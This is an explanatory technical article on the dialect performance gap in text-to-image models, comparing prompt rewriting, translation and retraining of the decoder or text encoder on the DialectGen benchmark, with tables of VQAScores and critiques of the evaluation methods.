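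The other two categories are interpersonal harm, such as abuse, and harm to society. Williams and colleagues cite research in which repeated exposure to harmful imagery predicted discrimination and hostility. If dialect prompts produced demeaning pictures of a group, those pictures could affect people who never use an image generator. Neither DrawL nor DialectGen tested for that.

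## Closing the gap by rewriting the prompt

The easiest way to narrow the gap is to change the prompt rather than the image model. If a language model first turns "a man selling brinjal" into "a man selling eggplant", an image model that never learned "brinjal" can still draw the right picture. Zhou and colleagues tested both general rewriting and translation into Standard American English. Translation helped more, but even with GPT-5 it closed only about a third of the gap on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

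### Expanding or translating

General rewriting makes every prompt longer and more specific. The procedure comes from OpenAI's paper on DALL-E 3, *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023). DALL-E 3 learned mostly from long, detailed captions written by software, so it works best with similar prompts. Users tend to write short prompts, so Betker and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make them "extremely detailed and descriptive", in 15 to 80 words. In one example they gave it, "a man holding a sword" becomes a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest, holding a sword that glows blue. The instruction does not mention dialect or translation, so GPT-4 translates a dialect word only if it happens to replace it while adding detail.

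For the translation method, Zhou and colleagues used either GPT-5 or Meta's LLaMA 3 to translate every prompt into SAE before giving it to the image model. Their paper does not include the instruction they gave the language models, so it is unclear whether it specified each prompt's dialect. A language model is more likely to translate "dai" as "midwife" if the instruction identifies the prompt as Indian English.

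### Results on Stable Diffusion

Zhou and colleagues tested these methods on a tenth of the DialectGen pairs, or about 42 per dialect. The table gives average VQAScores for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The last two columns show whether the methods worsen results for SAE users, using ordinary MS-COCO captions and DialectGen's extra prompts for polysemous words.

| Method | Dialect prompts | Matching SAE prompts | Ordinary captions | SAE sense of polysemous words |
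| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.80 | 77.91 | 75.49 | 72.84 |
| General rewriting | 58.48 | 78.80 | 74.03 | 71.33 |
| LLaMA 3 translation | 62.47 | 77.19 | 74.25 | 70.85 |
| GPT-5 translation | 64.60 | 77.58 | 74.30 | 71.08 |

LLaMA 3's published average on dialect prompts is 60.91, but its five dialect scores average 62.47, so the table uses 62.47. The other published averages match their dialect scores.

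General rewriting left the performance drop at 25.8 percent because it raised the dialect score by 0.7 points and the matching SAE score by 0.9. GPT-5 translation raised the dialect score by 6.8 points and reduced the drop to 16.7 percent. A perfect translator would turn each dialect prompt into its SAE counterpart and raise the dialect score by 20.1 points, to 77.91.

That share is surprisingly small for a model that, according to Zhou and colleagues, can often translate single dialect sentences accurately. The gains also varied by dialect. GPT-5 added about 10 points each for Indian and Singaporean English and 7 for Chicano English, but only 4 for British English and 2 for AAE.

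The methods do little harm to results for SAE users. Scores on ordinary captions fell by 1.2 to 1.5 points, and some or all of that drop could be chance because Zhou and colleagues used only 50 captions.

On Stable Diffusion XL, the average dialect score was 62.50 without treatment, 66.49 with general rewriting, 64.19 with LLaMA 3 translation and 69.47 with GPT-5 translation. These gains are less certain because the untreated scores are identical to those for the full set of short prompts, so Zhou and colleagues may have compared treated and untreated scores from different prompts. On the video model Wan 2.1, GPT-5 translation raised the average from 51.58 to 58.00, but the same doubt applies because the untreated scores match those for the full set of detailed prompts.

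### DALL-E 3 with and without its rewriter

DALL-E 3 normally rewrites prompts itself, and Zhou and colleagues report its results with and without rewriting. On short prompts, rewriting cut the overall performance drop by a quarter but made it larger for two of the five dialects.

| Dialect | Drop without rewriting | Drop with rewriting | Change in dialect score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAE | 18.97% | 22.11% | −3.35 points |
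| BrE | 3.58% | 6.48% | −1.44 points |
| ChE | 41.95% | 26.86% | +10.98 points |
| InE | 31.90% | 23.05% | +9.90 points |
| SgE | 25.56% | 12.74% | +10.47 points |
| Overall | 24.39% | 18.25% | +5.31 points |

The pictures for AAE prompts got worse in absolute terms, so better SAE pictures don't fully explain the larger drop. General rewriting also lowered the AAE score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 60.13 to 57.73, and the AAE scores for Stable Diffusion XL and Wan 2.1 fell too.

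A likely reason is that so many of the AAE test words are polysemous. If a rewriter interprets "whip" as a leather whip rather than a car, it will add details about leather, and the image model will not draw a car. A word such as "sotong" has no SAE meaning, so a rewriter that has learned the word will probably replace it with "squid". Comparing the rewritten prompts for polysemous words with those for other dialect words would test this explanation, but Zhou and colleagues do not report this comparison.

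It is also unclear how Zhou and colleagues obtained the results without rewriting. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a guide to DALL-E 3 on its Azure cloud service, states that customers could not turn the rewriter off. In an OpenAI forum thread, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a developer of the model suggested working around the rewriter by beginning the prompt with a request to use it "AS-IS". If Zhou and colleagues used this method, the rewriter may still have changed some prompts, and the true effect of rewriting could be larger than the table shows. Azure retired DALL-E 3 in March 2026, so nobody can repeat the comparison there.

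### How rewriting goes wrong

Zhou and colleagues give examples of several kinds of error but do not count how often each occurs.

| Original prompt | Meaning of the key word | Rewritten prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a photo of the matha | monastery (InE) | a photo of the math |
| a woman getting help from the dai | midwife (InE) | a woman receiving help from the dai |
| a guy feeling blur at the front of the class | confused (SgE) | a blurry guy at the front of the class |
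| two kids opening ang pow | red packets (SgE) | two happy children opening traditional red envelopes for Chinese New Year |
| a boy eating pani puri | a particular Indian snack | a boy enjoying a type of spicy Indian street food |

The language model treated "matha" as a typing error. Rewriters are useful partly because they correct such errors, as when Betker and colleagues show GPT-4 recovering "a small vessel" from "a smafml vessef". But "matha" looks much like a misspelling of "math" to a model that has not learned the word.

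The untranslated "dai" does the least harm, because the prompt is no harder for the image model to interpret than before. Rewriting makes the "blur" prompt worse because it removes "feeling", a clue that the word describes a state of mind. The new prompt describes a blurry person, so the image model generates one.

In the "ang pow" example, the language model translates the term correctly but adds a mention of Chinese New Year. The user asked for two children and some red packets, and the addition leads the image model to include lion dances, fireworks and crowds. The pani puri prompt needed no translation, but the language model replaced the name of the dish with a vague description, and the pictures showed crowded market stalls without the pani puri. Short prompts are especially vulnerable because a few added words can outweigh everything the user wrote.

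These last two errors are not specific to dialect. *Seeing is Believing* (2026), a paper on prompt rewriting in general, argues that expanding a prompt blindly distorts what the user meant.

### Why every prompt goes through the rewriter

A service could avoid harming SAE prompts by rewriting only dialect prompts, but it would first have to recognise them. The conversations in *DialectLLM* were each in one of nine national varieties of English, and even the best language models identified the right one only about 70 percent of the time. They tended to mistake other varieties for American or British English, and Claude Opus 4.1 recognised Canadian English in 33 percent of cases. Short conversations were often valid in several varieties, and a six-word image prompt usually contains even fewer clues.

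Sometimes a prompt doesn't indicate which meaning the user intends. In "a man in red pants", "pants" means trousers to an American and underwear to a British reader. A rewriter that always chooses the same meaning will fail some users, so the service would need to ask or use information about the user, such as a language setting.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a deployed system has to rewrite all prompts, including the many that are already in SAE. This adds computing cost and gives the language model a chance to spoil prompts that were fine. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common dialect words are. Suppose that translation adds 6.8 points to each prompt with a dialect word and takes L points from each of the others. If x is the share of prompts with a dialect word, the average score rises when

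6.8x > L(1 − x), or x > L / (6.8 + L).

In the GPT-5 results, L was 0.33 for the matching SAE prompts and 1.19 for the ordinary captions. Translation therefore improves results on average if more than about 5 percent of prompts contain a dialect word, using L = 0.33, or about 15 percent, using L = 1.19. Below these thresholds, a service might still accept a small average loss to treat its users more equally.

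A better rewriter would lower this threshold. A language model can process every prompt and still leave some unchanged, which the instruction in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) explicitly allows. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes an open image model whose rewriter is meant to translate the user's intent, and it states that a well-designed rewriter should never do worse than leaving the prompt alone.

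### What hidden rewriting adds

The "ang pow" example suggests that a rewriter may respond to a dialect word by adding cultural clichés. The best evidence on this comes from an audit by Urman and colleagues, published in September 2026, which tested languages and named countries, not English dialects. They wrote 280 prompts about everyday situations and translated each one for 31 combinations of language and place, adding the name of the place. For example, "a living room" became "a living room in Italy", written in Italian. With the plain English versions, this made 8,960 prompts, which they sent to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5.

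To measure how differently a rewriter treated each place, they compared the rewritten prompts with and without it:

markedness = 1 − cos(e₀, e₁),

where e₀ is the embedding of the rewritten plain prompt and e₁ is the embedding of the rewritten prompt that names the place. A value of 0 means that naming the place made no difference. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. The highest was 0.47, for Finnish prompts about Finland in DALL-E 3.

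A high value can be appropriate, because a living room in Finland should differ from one in Texas, but the additions were often clichés. For Swiss and Nordic places, at least one of the ten most distinctive added words appeared in 77 to 96 percent of the rewritten prompts, whatever the subject. The additions included snow for Finland and pyramids for Egypt. For the prompt "an opposition politician in Australia", DALL-E 3's rewriter added the Sydney Opera House and a koala.

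Urman and colleagues then checked whether the rewriting caused clichés in the pictures. They gave original English prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten versions to two open image models that have no rewriter, and had a vision-language model describe the pictures. Kangaroos became distinctive of the Australian pictures, and pubs of the British ones, only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, because the image models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts, though rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

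This part of the audit covered only four English-speaking countries and used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model chosen partly for its low cost, as the rewriter. It gives strong evidence that a rewriter can introduce stereotypes when a prompt names a country. A prompt with "brinjal" names no country, so the rewriter would first have to infer one from the word. The same method could test whether it does, by rewriting both prompts in each DialectGen pair and calculating the markedness between the results, with two separate rewrites of the same SAE prompt as a control for random variation.

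### When to use it and how to check it

Rewriting makes the most sense when the image model is closed, because an outside developer cannot retrain it. For an open model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, retraining the text encoder raised dialect scores about three times as much as the best rewriting did. Translation is a better choice than general expansion for narrowing the dialect gap, and it should be most reliable for words without a competing SAE meaning. For words that do have one, such as "whip", it would be safer to show the user the new prompt and let them correct it.

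Testers need to see the rewritten prompts as well as the images, but services don't always return them. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, Imagen 4 rewrites prompts by default, though developers can turn this off. It returns the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words, and DialectGen's prompts are short enough to meet that limit. xAI stopped returning rewritten prompts around March 2026, before Urman and colleagues could include its system in their audit.

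A speaker of the dialect can read the rewritten prompts to check whether the rewriter translated the key word correctly and whether it added anything the user did not ask for. The tester should still score the pictures against the original SAE prompt, not the rewritten one. If the rewriter mistakenly produces "a blurry guy at the front of the class", a picture of a blurry student will match that text, so scoring against it would hide the error.

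The test should also include SAE prompts, especially ones that use words like "whip" in their SAE sense, to see how much rewriting worsens results for other users. Rewriting varies from run to run, so each prompt needs several rewrites. Results should be reported separately for each dialect, since DALL-E 3's overall figure improved even though its result for AAE got worse.

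## Closing the gap by retraining the model

Adding dialect prompts to a safety filter's training data reduced its bias, and a similar approach can teach an image model dialect words. Retraining requires access to the model's parameters, so outside developers can retrain only open models. Zhou and colleagues retrained the image decoder and text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately. Retraining the decoder raised the average dialect score by at most 5.7 points and made the model much worse at SAE prompts. Retraining the encoder raised the dialect score by 19.9 points, almost to the SAE level, with little damage elsewhere. However, the encoder probably learned a list of about 175 words, and there is no sign that it would handle other dialect words any better than before.

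### Retraining the decoder

Developers who customise an image model usually leave the text encoder unchanged and retrain the U-Net, the network in the decoder that removes noise from the picture. Zhou and colleagues tried two common ways of doing this.

In ordinary fine-tuning, the model first draws a picture from an SAE prompt, such as "a man selling eggplant". Training then treats that picture as the right answer to "a man selling brinjal". At each step, software adds random noise ε to the picture, and the U-Net estimates that noise from the noisy picture xₜ, the noise level t and the dialect prompt pᵈ. The usual loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is the squared error of the estimate ε̂:

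L = |ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, pᵈ)|².

As the loss falls, the U-Net gets better at recovering a picture of eggplants when the prompt says "brinjal".

Diffusion DPO (direct preference optimisation) also gives the model a picture to avoid. The "winner" is a picture drawn from the SAE prompt and the "loser" is one drawn from the dialect prompt, and training treats both as answers to the dialect prompt. Let d(x) be the retrained model's error on picture x minus the original model's error on it. Leaving out some constants, the loss is

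L = −log σ(β [d(loser) − d(winner)]),

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the preference counts. The model can reduce this loss by getting better at the winner or worse at the loser.

The table compares these methods with the full encoder method, using the same small test set as the rewriting experiments. All scores are VQAScores.

| Retraining method | Dialect prompts | Matching SAE prompts | Drop | Ordinary captions | SAE sense of polysemous words |
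| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.80 | 77.91 | 25.8% | 75.49 | 72.84 |
| Decoder, fine-tuning | 60.94 | 69.08 | 11.8% | 65.01 | 52.13 |
| Decoder, Diffusion DPO | 63.52 | 68.56 | 7.4% | 63.94 | 50.32 |
| Text encoder, full method | 77.68 | 77.78 | 0.1% | 74.80 | 71.17 |

Diffusion DPO cut the performance drop from 25.8 to 7.4 percent, but mostly by making the SAE pictures worse. The gap shrank by 15.1 points, of which 5.7 came from better dialect pictures and 9.4 from worse SAE pictures.

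The African American English results are even more misleading. Before retraining, the model scored 60.13 on AAE prompts and 72.94 on their SAE equivalents. After DPO, the AAE score rose about 6 points to 66.31 and the SAE score fell about 10 points to 63.02, reversing the gap. A developer could report that the model no longer disadvantages AAE speakers, even though it now scores lower in both dialects than the original model did on SAE prompts.

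One likely reason for the damage is that the U-Net still receives the old numbers from the text encoder. For "whip", those numbers mostly represent a leather whip, and the U-Net has to learn to draw a car from them. It may then also draw a car for "a leather whip on a table", which would explain why the score for the SAE sense of polysemous words fell by more than 20 points. For "brinjal", the numbers encode little about eggplants, and the retrained model often learned only part of the association, such as the colour purple. For "a man hiking with his carnal", DPO occasionally produced the second person.

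DPO has a further problem when the original model already handles the dialect word correctly. The image generated from the dialect prompt may be good, but training still treats it as the losing image. This may be why DPO lowered the score for British English prompts from 69.39 to 68.91 while raising the scores for the other four dialects, though the drop is small enough to be chance.

### Retraining the text encoder

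If the encoder mapped "a man selling brinjal" to the same numbers as "a man selling eggplant", the decoder would draw eggplants without being retrained. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained only the encoder, using three losses. One teaches the encoder the dialect words, and the other two limit the side effects.

In the formulas below, E is the encoder being retrained and E₀ is a frozen copy of the original. The dialect learning loss is

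L_DL = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − cos(E(pᵢᵈ), E₀(pᵢˢ))],

where pᵢᵈ and pᵢˢ are the dialect and SAE prompts of a matched pair and N is the number of pairs in a batch, here 32. If the two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the pair adds 0.4 to the sum. Training moves the dialect embedding towards the SAE one until the similarity approaches 1 and the loss approaches 0.

The frozen copy gives the training a fixed target. If the SAE embedding could also move, the encoder could lower the loss by moving "eggplant" towards "brinjal", or by giving every prompt the same embedding. Either would make the two prompts match without teaching the model anything useful.

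The dialect loss does nothing to protect a word's other meaning. Moving "a parked whip" towards "a parked car" may also move "a leather whip on a table" in that direction. The polysemy control loss counteracts this with prompts pᵢᵐ that use such words in their SAE sense:

L_PC = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − cos(E(pᵢᵐ), E₀(pᵢᵐ))].

Both embeddings come from the same prompt, and the encoder and its frozen copy are identical before training, so the loss starts at zero. It rises only if the encoder starts to interpret the leather whip differently. Together, the two losses train the encoder to infer from the rest of the prompt which whip the user means.

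Most prompts contain no dialect word at all, and retraining could still change how the encoder handles them. The third loss tries to prevent this by preserving how each ordinary caption relates to a fixed set of pictures. It uses M = 1,024 captioned pictures from MS-COCO and works in four steps:

1. The frozen image encoder gives each picture an embedding, I₁ to I_M. These are the reference points.
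2. For each caption, the software calculates its similarity to every reference picture, once with the original encoder and once with the retrained one. This gives two lists of 1,024 similarities.
3. A softmax function turns each list into shares that add up to 1. For similarities s₁ to s_M, the share of picture j is exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).
4. The loss measures how far the new shares Q have moved from the original shares P, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and averages the result over the captions:

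KL(Q ‖ P) = Σⱼ Qⱼ log(Qⱼ / Pⱼ).

The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. Keeping it low should therefore keep a caption about a dog closer to the dog pictures than to the train pictures, by about the same margin as before. Language-model developers often use KL divergence to keep a retrained model close to the original. A language model outputs probabilities for words, but an encoder outputs only a position, so the probabilities have to come from comparing that position with reference pictures. If a text encoder has no matching image encoder, the frozen embeddings of the captions can replace the pictures as reference points.

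Zhou and colleagues add the three losses without weighting them, so the formulas as published would give the third loss very little influence. With only three reference pictures, for example, a dog caption might have similarities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15 to them. If retraining changes all three to 0.20, the caption is no longer closer to the dog picture than to the other two, yet the KL loss is only 0.003. By comparison, a dialect prompt with a similarity of 0.6 to its SAE counterpart contributes 0.4. Multiplying the similarities by a large constant before step 3, as CLIP does in its own training, would fix this. The original code may include such a factor, which is worth checking before training.

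### What each loss contributes

To find out which losses mattered, Zhou and colleagues repeated the training on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different combinations of losses. They also tried a simpler alternative to the KL loss that keeps each caption's embedding close to either its original embedding ("text cosine") or the embedding of its picture ("image cosine").

| Losses | Dialect prompts | Ordinary captions | SAE sense of polysemous words |
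| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No retraining | 57.80 | 75.49 | 72.84 |
| Dialect learning only | 78.02 | 67.14 | 46.30 |
| Dialect learning + text cosine | 77.93 | 67.06 | 46.39 |
| Dialect learning + image cosine | 78.00 | 67.73 | 46.48 |
| Dialect learning + text KL | 77.78 | 72.68 | 52.72 |
| Dialect learning + image KL | 78.12 | 71.69 | 53.41 |
| Dialect learning + text KL + polysemy control | 77.74 | 72.71 | 70.15 |
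| Dialect learning + image KL + polysemy control | 77.68 | 74.80 | 71.17 |

Dialect learning alone produced the entire dialect gain. It also cut the score for the SAE sense of polysemous words by 26.5 points, more than either way of retraining the decoder did. The model had apparently learned that "whip" means a car and no longer gave enough weight to the rest of the prompt.

The matching SAE prompts did not reveal this damage because they use "car" in place of "whip", so they cannot show what has happened to the word "whip". Their average was 78.22 after dialect learning alone, slightly higher than the 77.91 before it. A tester who looked only at the matched pairs would have concluded that the repair had done no harm.

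The KL loss recovered about 5 points on ordinary captions but left most of the damage to polysemous words. Adding polysemy control reversed nearly all of that damage, raising the score on those words by more than 17 points with either version of the KL loss. The final model scored 0.7 points lower on ordinary captions and 1.7 points lower on polysemous words than it did before retraining.

It is hard to explain why the text cosine loss did nothing for the ordinary captions while polysemy control worked very well for the polysemous prompts. The two have the same form, since both keep a prompt's new embedding close to its original one. Polysemy control was also never tested without a KL loss, so it is unclear whether the method needs all three parts.

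The comparison with the decoder is not entirely fair either, because the full encoder method has two losses that protect SAE, whereas ordinary fine-tuning has none and DPO only compares the retrained model with the original on the dialect task. Mixing ordinary captions and polysemous prompts into decoder training might prevent much of the damage, but it would not obviously help the decoder learn more dialect words. The encoder has a clear advantage in learning dialect, since it gained 20.2 points when trained without the protective losses, while DPO gained 5.7.

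### The gains on one scale

In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues report a gain of less than 7 points for common repairs and a relative gain of 34.4 percent for the encoder method. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same scales.

| Method | Gain in points | Relative gain | Share of the original gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoder fine-tuning | 3.1 | 5.4% | 16% |
| Diffusion DPO | 5.7 | 9.9% | 28% |
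| GPT-5 translation | 6.8 | 11.8% | 34% |
| Text encoder, full method | 19.9 | 34.4% | 99% |

The last column divides the gain by 20.1 points, the gap between the dialect and SAE scores before any repair. It is the most informative of the three columns because it shows how much of the gap remains, and a drop in the SAE score cannot inflate it.

The gain differed greatly between dialects, mostly because some started further behind. Scores rose by 30 points for Indian English, about 25 for Chicano English, about 24 for Singaporean English, 12 for African American English and 7 for British English. African American English still had the lowest score, at 72.61, but the SAE versions of its prompts had scored only 72.94 before retraining, so it had little room to rise further.

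### Larger models and training costs

The method also worked on two larger models. Zhou and colleagues used the text version of the KL loss for both because of the models' encoders.

| Model | Retraining | Dialect prompts | Ordinary captions | SAE sense of polysemous words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion XL | None | 62.50 | 86.21 | 78.21 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Diffusion DPO | 66.89 | 72.03 | 50.29 |
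| Stable Diffusion XL | Text encoder | 85.99 | 85.45 | 78.08 |
| Wan 2.1 (video) | None | 51.58 | 77.73 | 71.29 |
| Wan 2.1 (video) | Decoder fine-tuning | 54.81 | 54.18 | 43.66 |
| Wan 2.1 (video) | Text encoder | 75.02 | 76.89 | 71.12 |

As with rewriting, the exact gains are uncertain because the untreated dialect scores may come from different prompts. After training, Stable Diffusion XL also scored 1.6 points higher on dialect prompts than the original model's published SAE score of 84.43. Training only moves dialect prompts towards their SAE counterparts, so it should not make them score higher, and the excess is probably due to chance or a difference between the sets of prompts. Neither problem is large enough to explain a gain of 23 points.

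Retraining takes little computing time. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, 30 passes through the training data took less than an hour on one Nvidia RTX A6000, a professional graphics card. Stable Diffusion XL took about an hour on four of these cards. A rewriter, by contrast, adds computation to every prompt for as long as the service runs.

### Whether the encoder learned more than a word list

Zhou and colleagues used 80 percent of DialectGen for training, 10 percent for validation and 10 percent for testing. They do not state whether they divided the data by prompt or by word, so it is unclear how far these results apply to new words.

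The difference matters because the prompts for each word are so similar. In the public dataset, the AAE word "kicks" appears in "dirty kicks", "retro kicks", "brown kicks" and three other short prompts. If a random split put "brown kicks" in the test set, several of the others would almost certainly be in the training set. If a word has 12 prompts, each with an 80 percent chance of being used for training, the chance that a given test prompt has none of the other 11 in the training set is 0.2¹¹, or about 1 in 49 million. A random split would therefore test whether the encoder can handle a word it was trained on in a slightly different prompt.

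Splitting the data by word would have left about 17 of the roughly 175 words only in the test set. That would have been a much harder test, because the encoder would have had to handle words it had not been retrained on.

The public dataset does not label its rows as training or test, but the results indicate that the training and test prompts almost certainly share their dialect words. Learning that "whip" can mean a car provides no information about what "brinjal" means, and none of the three losses could supply it. If the dialect words in the test had been unseen, the dialect score should have risen only a little, perhaps because the encoder had learned to rely more on context. Instead, it rose enough to close 99 percent of the gap.

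The method could still be useful. A service could train the encoder on several thousand dialect words collected from dictionaries and add new slang every few months. But this would be closer to giving the model a glossary than to teaching it a dialect.

The comparison omits a much simpler alternative that needs no retraining. Software could use the training list as a glossary and replace each dialect word with its SAE equivalent before the prompt reaches the model. If the list included every test word, each dialect prompt would become its SAE counterpart and score 77.91 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, slightly more than with the retrained encoder.

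Simple replacement fails when a word has another meaning, turning "a leather whip on a table" into "a leather car on a table". The advantage of retraining the encoder is that it can use the rest of the prompt to choose between meanings, and the high scores on both dialect and polysemous prompts suggest that it does. A fairer test would compare the two methods separately on words like "brinjal", where replacement should be enough, and words like "whip", where it is not.

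Zhou and colleagues also say in one place that they measured the results on the test set and in another that they used the validation set. They chose the version of the encoder with the lowest validation loss, so results on the validation set would be slightly inflated. The effect is probably small compared with a gain of 20 points.

### Side effects the tests could miss

The evidence that retraining hardly affects ordinary prompts comes mainly from 50 MS-COCO captions. With so few captions, a difference of a point or two between methods could easily be chance. For example, the text version of the KL loss scored 1.0 point higher than the image version without polysemy control, but 2.1 points lower with it.

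The 50 captions also come from the same MS-COCO collection as the 1,024 used in training, and Zhou and colleagues do not mention keeping the two samples separate. Even if the samples do not overlap, the captions describe everyday photographs, so they provide little evidence about long prompts, artistic styles or unusual subjects. The KL loss does not specifically protect these either.

Ambiguous training pairs are a more specific risk. The public dataset pairs "broken glass" with "broken mirror", so the dialect loss trains the encoder to treat "broken glass" as a broken mirror. Someone who wants a picture of a smashed window may then get a mirror. The polysemy prompts for this word include "a drinking glass on the table" and "a wine glass next to cheese", where the context rules out a mirror, so testing with them would not reveal a change in how the model handles a short, ambiguous prompt.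 Ambiguous pairs also distort the score when testers use them to measure the gap.

Other words, such as "kicks" and "rocket" (the British word for arugula), have no such protection because the dataset does not mark them as polysemous. The dialect loss moves "a burger topped with fresh rocket" towards arugula, and no prompt about a spacecraft counteracts that shift. The KL loss may help a little, but everyday captions seldom mention rockets. The polysemy test also misses these words because it uses the same labels. A developer should add SAE prompts for them before training and reserve some of those prompts for the test.

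### Adapters for language models

Researchers had already tried to make language models handle dialects better by training small add-ons called adapters. A common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves an original table of parameters W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million values. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the adapter contains only 16,000. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

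Training a separate adapter for every dialect is laborious, and new dialects keep emerging. Xiao, Held and colleagues therefore used a hypernetwork, a network that generates the adapter's values, in *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects*. It uses linguists' knowledge of dialects and improved results on dialects that were absent from its training. This probably works because dialects share many grammatical features, such as double negatives. They have far fewer distinctive words in common, so a hypernetwork would still need to be given the meaning of a word like "brinjal".

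*Improving Dialect Robustness in Large Language Models via LoRA and Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes two other designs. DialectFusion trains one adapter per dialect and then merges them. DialectMoE places several adapters inside the model as "experts", and the model learns how to use them. Both designs did better than ordinary LoRA training on tests of sentiment and sarcasm with five open language models.

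An adapter on an image model's text encoder could solve the problem of "broken glass" and "rocket". A British user could switch on the British adapter and get arugula for "rocket", while everyone else kept the original encoder. The service would need a language setting, because a short prompt rarely reveals the user's dialect. Merging the adapters would make the setting unnecessary but bring back the conflict between meanings. No one appears to have published such an adapter, or any later encoder repair for English dialects in image generation.
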